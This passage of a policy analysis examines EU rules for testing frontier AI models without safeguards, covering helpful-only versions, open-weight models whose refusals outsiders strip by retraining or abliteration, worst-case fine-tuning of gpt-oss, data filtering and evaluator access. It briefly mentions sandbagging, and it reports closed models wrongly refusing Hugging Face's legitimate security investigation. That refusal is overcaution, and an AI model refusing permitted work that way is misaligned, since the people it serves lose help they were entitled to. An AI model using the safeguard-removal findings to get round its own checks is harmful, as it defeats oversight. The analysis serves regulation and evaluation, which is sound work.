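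Providers must also report how they elicited the model, how its scores compare across versions and settings, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are a simple check for refusals. If a model refused 60% of the questions, the chance that five random samples would contain no refusal is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If it refused 15%, as Astra did on TroubleshootingBench, the chance is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, but only about 4% with 20 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a result is close to a tier boundary.

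This information may arrive after the model is on sale. A provider acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 working days if it first sends an interim one. The interim report must include the reasons for going ahead and any major changes to the risk landscape, but it can omit the comparison.

The public may never see the comparison. Under Measure 10.2, providers publish summaries only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

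### How the wording changed

The drafters published a first draft in 2024, a second in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more explicit than the final text about testing without safeguards as a way of eliciting ability:

| Subject | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of elicitation | Fine-tuning, prompts, tools, disabling safeguards, base models, helpful-only models | Fine-tuning, prompts, tools, computing time, rate limits |
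| Helpful-only models | One possible elicitation technique | A version that evaluators should get, "if it exists" |
| Refusals in test results | Testers should have the resources to identify them | Testers should have the resources to identify and fix them |
| Effort on the most severe risks | Roughly equal to the provider's leading non-safety research projects | At least state of the art, with no comparison to other projects |
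| Safety margin for test results | Covers under-elicitation, later improvements and general uncertainty | Also covers safeguards that people get around or switch off |

The second draft also suggested numerical targets. For example, engineers would spend on average 75% as many hours eliciting a model's capabilities when assessing the most severe risks as they spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced all such targets with stronger reporting. It already included a commitment to consider how effective and robust safeguards are when analysing risk. It also referred to "safe originator models", apparently an earlier name for the reference models in the final code.

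So the final code has fewer explicit instructions to test without safeguards but a clearer duty to deal with refusals. These texts don't explain why helpful-only models moved from the list of techniques to the rules on access. The drafters may have wanted to keep the list short, or providers may have objected to it.

### Can a provider avoid making a helpful-only version?

A provider that has never made a helpful-only model could argue that the words "if it exists" excuse it from making one. Its evaluators would then get the safety-trained model with the classifiers turned off. The provider could point out that the rules on access don't mention creating a new version, and that the drafters removed helpful-only models from the list of elicitation techniques. It could also argue that such a version may be misaligned or may sandbag, and is dangerous to keep.

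The wording supports part of this argument. The code doesn't require every provider to make a helpful-only model, and neither did the second draft, which presented the technique as something elicitation "could include". But "if it exists" applies to the helpful-only model, which is only an example of a version with the fewest safeguards. If a provider has no helpful-only model, evaluators are still entitled to whichever existing version has the fewest safeguards.

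The provider must also satisfy Appendix 3.2 whether or not a helpful-only version exists. If refusals lower the provider's test results, it has not kept the risk of under-elicitation low, and if attackers could train the refusals away, it has not matched the relevant misuse actors. Fine-tuning is a listed technique for solving both problems. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best, and "state of the art" goes beyond that. Anthropic and OpenAI already use helpful-only models for some of their most serious tests, which makes the method hard to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that the whole industry accepts it.

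The phrase also has a reasonable purpose. Measure 5.1 lists filtering training data as a safeguard. To get a version without that safeguard, a provider that removed virology papers before pre-training would have to train a second model from scratch, which could cost as much as training the first.

European lawyers usually interpret a rule by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) uses this method to interpret the code's rules on who manages risk inside a company. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. The study doesn't cover testing, but the same approach would favour a strict reading of Appendix 3.2, particularly as the chapter's introduction says that the chapter should be interpreted according to its purpose. Proportionality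 could help a small provider, or one whose model is clearly far from any dangerous tier.

Whether a provider needs a helpful-only model should depend on how often its model refuses. If a model answers every question in a hacking test, there is little reason to retrain it. If it refuses a few questions, the provider can count them as correct, as OpenAI does for its lower biological tier. But counting refusals as correct would give the invented safety-trained model, which solved 23 tasks and refused 60, a score of 83. If a tier started at 70, the provider would have to treat the model as having reached it, although the helpful-only version scores 58. The provider could avoid this by making the helpful-only version.

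No known AI Office guidance addresses the phrase. The Office could clarify it by stating that a provider may do without a helpful-only model only if it reports the tested model's refusal rates and shows that its conclusion would hold even if the tested model had answered every refused question correctly.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, providers can skip the independent external evaluation for that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release under Measure 3.5. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, they can also skip the report updates otherwise due every six months for their most capable models. They still have to run their own tests and send the AI Office a Model Report.

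Under Appendix 2.1, a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full risk assessment. A later model must have gone through it with an acceptable result. In either case, the provider must know the model well, so the reference will usually be one of its own. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time.

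Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must then meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its capabilities, propensities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

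In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, but the appendix doesn't specify which one. A provider might be tempted to compare the older model's score without refusals with the new model's score after refusal training. The table shows what should happen with a reference model that solves 40 of 100 tasks without refusals.

| Invented new model | Score with refusals | Score without refusals | Safeguards compared with the reference | Exempt? |
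|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 58 | The same | No, because it is more capable |
| B | 20 | 38 | The same | Yes, if nothing else has changed |
| C | 30 | 38 | Weaker | No, because the risk has grown |
| D | 5 | 58 | Much stronger | No, because it is more capable |

Models A and D would qualify for the exemption on their scores with refusals, but using those scores would be a mistake. Providers must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which brings in the elicitation rules of Appendix 3. Readers of the provider's own Model Report could also notice the mistake by comparing the 23 with the 58, since the report must include results from a fully elicited model as well as the reasons for claiming the exemption.

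Better safeguards can't make up for a higher score, because a model must meet all three conditions. But they do help indirectly. A very capable reference model may have acceptable risks only because of its filters, and a new model with the same ability and filters can then qualify by comparison. If someone finds a way around those filters, both models become dangerous. The provider then has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

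Minor increases could also add up. The developer of an exempt model still completes the risk assessment and sends a report, so that model can become the reference for the next one. If each of five successive models scored 2 points more than the one before, the last would score 10 points above the original, and no outside evaluator would have tested any of them. Each step needs a margin for uncertainty, but Appendix 2 does not address the total increase. The AI Office could fix this by accepting only reference models that independent evaluators have tested.

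This exemption probably matters more for smaller and cheaper models than for flagships, because a new flagship normally scores higher than its predecessor and so fails the second condition.

### Guidance and practice in 2026

The AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the code in the Signatory Taskforce. The Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office used a meeting in July 2026 to explain Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. That monitoring can include analyzing how people use a model, and the results should feed into the risk assessment. This analysis will help test the deployed configuration, since real traffic may show jailbreaks that testers missed, but it can't replace a test of the model's full ability.

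Under Measure 3.5, providers should also give independent evaluators access after release to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". Providers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days.

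At the same meeting, the AI Office said that providers may rely on marginal-risk clauses, which judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A company that wants to use such a clause in its own framework will need comparable results for its model and the models already on the market. If only the other models' scores include refusals, the comparison will overstate the danger the company's model adds, and if only its own score includes them, the comparison will understate it.

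OpenAI has publicly described how its safety work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Model Report to the AI Office should be clearer than Astra's public system card about which version produced each score.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that providers still have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk, and that they have focused their evaluations on the standard public product. They have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers looser restrictions, the report finds. The code's glossary counts a version with looser safeguards as part of "the model", so the gap is more in practice than in the code. The gap matters because someone who tricks or bribes their way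 into such a programme faces fewer filters than the public does.

Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that nobody compels them to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. This is too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to document key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. Her point is stronger for companies that haven't signed, and for the public, who may never learn whether a low score came from a model that could not answer or from one that refused.

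## What should be tested when anyone can download the weights?

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so the tests should cover what other people could turn it into, including a version without refusals and a version trained to be more dangerous. A test of the released version mainly shows how the model behaves for people who don't alter it.

A product such as Claude Fable has a definite deployed configuration because Anthropic runs it on its own servers. An open-weight model has none, because each user decides whether to run any classifier the developer publishes with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes such filters as valuable but trivial to disable. The developer also can't check users' accounts or see what they ask the model.

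Refusal training is in the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps it, but users can weaken it, deliberately or by accident, when they change the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further training on conversations with only harmless answers. The model's compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 0% to 86%.

The developer can't take a release back either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer that underestimates a hosted model's abilities can add a filter the next day, but an underestimated open-weight model stays in circulation while methods for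 bringing out its abilities improve.

### How far the safeguards come off

Dombrowski and Bowen had earlier argued that companies should report results from before and after safeguards. With their toolkit, they measured both for ten main models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, in Meta's Llama-3 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The ideal measure would be a set of truly dangerous requests with expert answers, but they know of no such set, and publishing one would be a hazard. They estimate it instead:

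effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on harmless proxy questions × share of dangerous requests complied with.

The researchers measure accuracy with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of mildly worded questions. They count the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so a refusal can't lower the score. They measure compliance with a new set of openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and another model judges the replies. The table gives the biology results for Llama. Its last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures. Every altered model went through the same kind of retraining.

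| Parameters | Accuracy after alteration | Compliance, original | Compliance, altered | Effective capability, original | Effective capability, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

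Removing the safeguards left accuracy almost unchanged, so refusal training had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. The gap in effective capability between altered and original models grows with size, mainly because larger models know more. From the smallest Llama to the largest, accuracy rises by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after alteration by about 1.4, which together double the altered models' effective capability. The original models stay near zero because they refuse, except for the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied with 18% of requests. Its gap (0.49) is therefore slightly smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's (0.53).

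The Qwen models show a second reason. The smallest original model complied with 74% of the biology requests, so it had almost no safeguards to remove, and retraining made it less capable. The 72-billion-parameter original complied with 21%. The gap is about 0.6 for both the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, so it had stopped growing by the 32-billion size.

Retraining also made most Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. A judge rated their answers 10 to 30 points lower, though larger models lost less. A second method, which needs no retraining, left quality almost unchanged and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's compliance to 99%. A developer that tries only one method may therefore underestimate its model.

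The formula gives only a rough measure. A model that knew nothing and refused nothing would score 0.25 by guessing on a four-option test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP, which is not far below the smallest Llama's 57%. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, which would make their estimate too high. They studied only two families of models, none with safeguards designed to resist alteration. In a shorter summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), they add that the toolkit has only two removal methods and small data sets. Their finding that the safeguards are easy to remove doesn't depend on precise scores, because compliance rose from 3% or less to at least 58% in four of the five Llama models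 in the table.

Removing safeguards has become much easier since then. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered Llama answered questions about a biological toxin that the original had refused to discuss. In tests by the newspaper and Alice, an AI safety company, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The developer of one free removal tool claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads.

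WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, those with the refusal pattern removed, on the hosting site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures don't show how many people misuse the models. The article notes that the models run on people's own computers, so there is little evidence of what people do with them. Some uses are legitimate, such as simulating possible attacks for the police.

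Tech Against Terrorism, a UK non-profit, published a broader test in October 2026. It tested 134 models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. Each model's score out of 100 measures how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after someone had removed its refusals, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. All 13 altered models in the study failed, according to The National.

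The benchmark measures compliance, not whether an answer would work. A score of 3 means the altered Llama almost never refuses. In the toolkit study, the same 8-billion-parameter model had 73% accuracy in biology, compared with 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, so removing its refusals didn't make it the more dangerous of the two.

Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones when both had their safeguards. A regulator who tested only released versions would therefore miss that outsiders can alter open-weight models but not closed ones. The results also depended on who users said they were. Models gave a usable answer to just under 2% of requests from a self-declared terrorist and 16.9% from a self-declared safety researcher.

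Hugging Face objected that "abliterated" doesn't mean "harmful" and cited its own experience. When OpenAI's agents attacked its servers, advanced closed models mistook the company's investigation for an attack and refused to help, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead. This is a good reason not to treat every altered model as a threat, but it doesn't make the released version better to test, since investigators and attackers can both remove refusals.

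### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of text-only open-weight models, in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous outsiders could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

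A helpful-only test shows what a model can already do. The second step goes further because someone who downloads the weights can also teach the model new skills. The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The EU code uses a similar group to set its minimum for security.

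For comparison, they tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. They used a helpful-only o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary o3 for the hacking tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the research paper give these comparisons with human experts for the most capable biology version:

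| Test | Human comparison | gpt-oss after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | 20%, experts | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, average | Above |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 80%, experts' most common answers | Below |
| Published lab protocols | 54%, experts | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, strong expert | Below |

On the first test, the released version scored zero because it refused every question. A developer that tested only that version would have reported that the model had no ability, even though the altered model beat the experts on the same test.

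In the paper, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on lab knowledge and lower on the other biology tests. In the model card, o3 scored higher on the lab knowledge test as well, but the card's figures come from the release version and the paper's from a slightly earlier checkpoint. On four tests by SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

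The harmful training improved hacking ability much less. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered version improved slightly, within the margin of error, and scored 3 points below o3. No model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed.

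OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after the harmful training. The classification therefore rested on the altered versions as well as the model that people would download. The model card emphasises that the altered model fell short at debugging laboratory procedures and could not work with images.

The comparison with o3 also influenced the conclusion, and that comparison is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier decision to place o3 below High. OpenAI had recently treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution. A regulator would want to know how close o3 was to the High threshold.

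The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's ability. Their training data was small, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's training data. But they used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which few attackers would have. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the academic Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked highly urgent.

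The test result will also go out of date. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 48%. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held for this skill, an open-weight model could reach Astra's score between March and September 2027.

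It is unclear whether any developer has repeated this exercise for a 2026 open-weight release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with published results from this kind of pre-release testing, but their examples are from 2025. Reporting from 2026 suggests that the practice is still rare. After the Financial Times tests, Google said its open models go through rigorous internal evaluations, and a person close to Meta said the company assesses capabilities before release. In The Irish Times's report, neither mentioned testing a version with its refusals removed. In October, Tech Against Terrorism was still asking developers to test how hard their safeguards are to remove and to publish the results, according to The National.

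### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Developers have tried to build safeguards that outsiders can't easily remove. Some methods modify a finished model, for example by disrupting how it processes dangerous subjects, but these have mostly failed. According to Casper and colleagues, when independent researchers attack such models, the best ones resist several hundred steps of retraining (a step is one small update to the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

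Filtering the training data is more promising because the model never learns the hazardous material. For the "Deep Ignorance" experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. An automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats and let the other 91.6% through. A classifier could then examine the flagged documents, or the filter could discard them all. The full pipeline used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

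The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and much worse on questions related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still did poorly on those questions. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. Retraining on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

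Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on these questions. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of such material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents, so a thorough test of a filtered model should include that attack.

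O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right paper could read it without the model, so the model's help may be limited. This is more reassuring when the user needs a single fact than when they must combine many papers in a long project and understand what went wrong.

The models were also far smaller than those the EU's rules target. By the Commission's rough formula, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions, so it had less knowledge to lose than a leading model would. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two GPUs (the chips used for AI training), so a well-funded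 attacker could run a much larger attack. The main obstacle might be finding enough good training material.

OpenAI's test of data filtering on a larger model, gpt-oss, was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that had not had the same reduction, and concluded that the reduction had little effect. This doesn't contradict "Deep Ignorance", because halving a data set leaves plenty to learn from, while the "Deep Ignorance" experiment removed everything that its filter flagged.

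Other studies have also had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and does less to stop a model from learning a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh, a University of Chicago researcher interviewed by the Financial Times, worries that a model without dangerous knowledge could fail to recognise malicious requests.

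A test of only the released model can't show whether a low score comes from effective filtering, which lowers the score of every version, or from refusals. Whether the law should give developers credit for filtering is a separate question.

### Safeguards that suit an open release

Under the EU code of practice, a safeguard has to be robust enough for the way a provider releases its model. The evidence above shows how much this depends on whether the weights are public:

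| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Work unless users get around them | Users can switch them off |
| Account checks and monitoring | Can detect and block misuse | Not available to the developer |
| Refusal training | Works unless users find a jailbreak | Users can remove it, sometimes in minutes |
| Filtered training data | Lowers ability in the filtered subject | Can survive some retraining, but not retraining combined with supplied documents |
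| Withdrawing the model | Ends access | Existing copies remain |

The invented model described earlier solves 58 of 100 dangerous tasks without refusals. Testers who attack the hosted product get it to solve 9, and the provider accepts at most 15. If the provider publishes the weights, the hosted result becomes almost irrelevant, because anyone can obtain a version that solves about 58, and somebody who retrains it for harm might reach 65. The model could be acceptable as a hosted product but not as a download, even though its capability tier would be the same. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center at West Point article on an earlier pilot of the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, similarly argues that dangerous abilities without robust guardrails raise the question of whether a developer should release the model at all.

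The code also calls for providers to keep watching for risks after release, but the provider of a downloadable model sees little of how people use it. The tests before release therefore need to find more of the risks. A developer can learn something before it publishes the weights by releasing the model in stages, for example through an API to a small group and then to the public. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can still change its plans at each stage. The developer can also let outsiders try to retrain the model through an interface it monitors.

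The original developer should do these tests, because people who strip the refusals from a model and upload it are unlikely to carry out a risk assessment. CBS News reports that altered versions of popular models appear less than three days after release.

### Should the test count only added risk?

Some developers argue that a worst-case test overstates the danger of an open release, because attackers already have other models. If a public model can guide someone through a dangerous experiment, publishing a second one with the same ability gives that person nothing new. Withholding it would still prevent researchers from studying it, stop hospitals and companies from running it on private data, and leave a few large firms with more control over the technology. On this view, the test should measure only the difference between the new model and the best model already available.

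OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss and also tested the model against the company's own thresholds. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add, because OpenAI could not intervene after publishing it. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological ability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

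The comparison probably overstated the contribution of gpt-oss. The researchers bypassed the other models' refusals but didn't train those models for harmful ability or give them the same tools. With that training and those tools, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking might have scored higher, which would have made the contribution of gpt-oss look even smaller.

But the answer also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, although its abilities had not changed. Under a rule that counted only added risk, a developer could sometimes improve its case by waiting for a competitor to release a model first.

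Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a High or Critical level even if no single release was a large step. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what was already public, and each release would make the next easier to justify. The AI Office has said that providers may rely on this argument only in exceptional circumstances.

A comparison of scores can also miss how many people can run each model. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that ran on a laptop and matched the scores of a much larger one would make the same ability available to more people. Wallace and colleagues list how easy a model is to retrain and run among the factors their scores leave out.

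The added-risk argument made little difference to the classification of gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already concluded that the altered model was below High. The argument becomes important when a model is above a threshold and its developer wants to release it because similar models are already public. A regulator would then need to know the model's full ability after alteration, which decides its tier, and how much more it can do than existing models altered in the same way. That difference can inform the release decision, as long as the developer also explains what happens if other developers make the same argument.

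## Who may test a model without its safeguards, and what can go wrong?

Only the developer of a closed model has the versions without safeguards. Someone with an ordinary account can look for jailbreaks, but can't switch off a classifier on the developer's servers or retrain the weights stored there. A rule that classifies models by what they can do without safeguards therefore works only if developers test honestly or give outsiders access to those versions. Open-weight models avoid this problem.

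In spring 2026 the EU had a law on powerful models but could not examine some of them. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The UK's AISI had already tested Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Mythos 5 still refuses some requests, so this access did not give ENISA a helpful-only model.

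### What an evaluator needs

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary account to full control of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe four depths of access to the model:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Benefit | Risk or drawback |
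|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Little security risk for the developer | Safeguards hide the model's ability, and any discovery comes after release |
| Black-box | Question the model and read its answers, including a helpful-only version or one with classifiers off | A better estimate of the model's highest ability | Results depend heavily on the evaluator's prompts |
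| Grey-box | Also read the model's probabilities for each next word fragment, and retrain it on chosen data | More precise results, and hidden abilities come out | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design, and their methods could leak |
| White-box | Also see and change everything inside the model | The best chance of finding hidden abilities | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model |

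Helpful-only models are in the black-box row because the evaluator only needs to ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access can partly replace them. An evaluator who can see a closed model's probabilities could score multiple-choice exams by taking the most probable option as the answer, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with open-weight models. Refusals would then not affect the score. An evaluator who can retrain the model can also remove its refusals, which helps when the developer has never made a helpful-only version.

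Probabilities also save time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can directly estimate how likely a particular answer is.

An evaluator needs information about the training data, the deployed configuration, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. An evaluator who knows the system prompt can tell whether a model failed a question because of an instruction or because it didn't know the answer. Full internal reports can also show that a developer published only scores from a version with safeguards. But those reports may contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards that would help an attacker if leaked.

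Evaluators often get too little time. The EU code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a few weeks, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much that the results describe an outdated version.

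Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage the risks of deeper access by having evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and use expiring accounts on an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They base their argument on public documents, expert discussions and practice in other industries, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. The case for grey-box access is stronger because companies have already offered several parts of it.

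### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to run its own evaluation of a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this to check whether a provider is meeting its duties, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk category.

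Neither ground mentions classification. This omission should make little difference when a provider contests its classification, because the duties still apply in the meantime. It matters more for a very efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission might want to test such a model before designating it, but the model would not yet be in the category, and its provider might not have breached any duty. The Commission might then have to rely on documents or the provider's cooperation.

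The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the access that the Commission can ask for. This includes access through an API, internal access, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also set a deadline and minimum connection speeds.

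The regulation doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but three of its provisions probably cover them. Providers must not impose "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a classifier that blocks most of an exam would be such a constraint. If employees can use a helpful-only model, the Commission can ask for the same access. And if the Commission obtains the weights, its own experts can remove the model's refusals.

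A provider could reply that the Commission had the chance to name these versions and didn't. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for this in April on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He argued that a test of the deployed configuration alone could hide abilities relevant to systemic risk. The final regulation adopted little of what he proposed:

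| Uuk's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Explicit access to versions from before and after safeguards | Names neither |
| Experts declare their interests | Adopted in part; experts must make a declaration |
| Longer tests for complex or risky models | Sets no length for tests |
| Published summaries of the findings | No such duty |
| Emergency measures at any stage | Available only before formal proceedings open |

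The omission doesn't settle the question, because the list of kinds of access is open-ended and the Commission may have thought the general wording was enough. The Commission has a weaker case for making a provider create a helpful-only model that doesn't exist. The regulation requires access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and that wording is hard to stretch to a version nobody has made. The Commission would do better to ask for the weights or for permission to retrain the model.

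### Who can act as the Commission's expert

The Commission can appoint independent experts through an open call, from a standing list or by ordinary procurement, and it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts, between the experts and AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must protect confidential information, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

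The most experienced testers often work with the companies whose models they would examine. SecureBio and Irregular, for example, both tested GPT-6 Astra before or around its release. A strict reading of the rules would exclude some of the best candidates, but a loose one could leave the Commission relying on people who need the provider's goodwill for their next project. Uuk proposed letting people with recent industry ties serve until August 2028, then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also proposed that experts should not work for a provider for 12 months after serving. This seems a sensible compromise for a small field, although the independence of the first evaluations would be the most open to doubt.

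The AI Office is separately deciding what to expect from the outside evaluators that providers use. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) describes a July workshop at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system. Evaluators would need subject knowledge, skill in testing models, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Office says its views may change. According to the European Commission's invitation, the workshop did not cover the experts the Commission itself appoints.

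### What happens if a provider refuses

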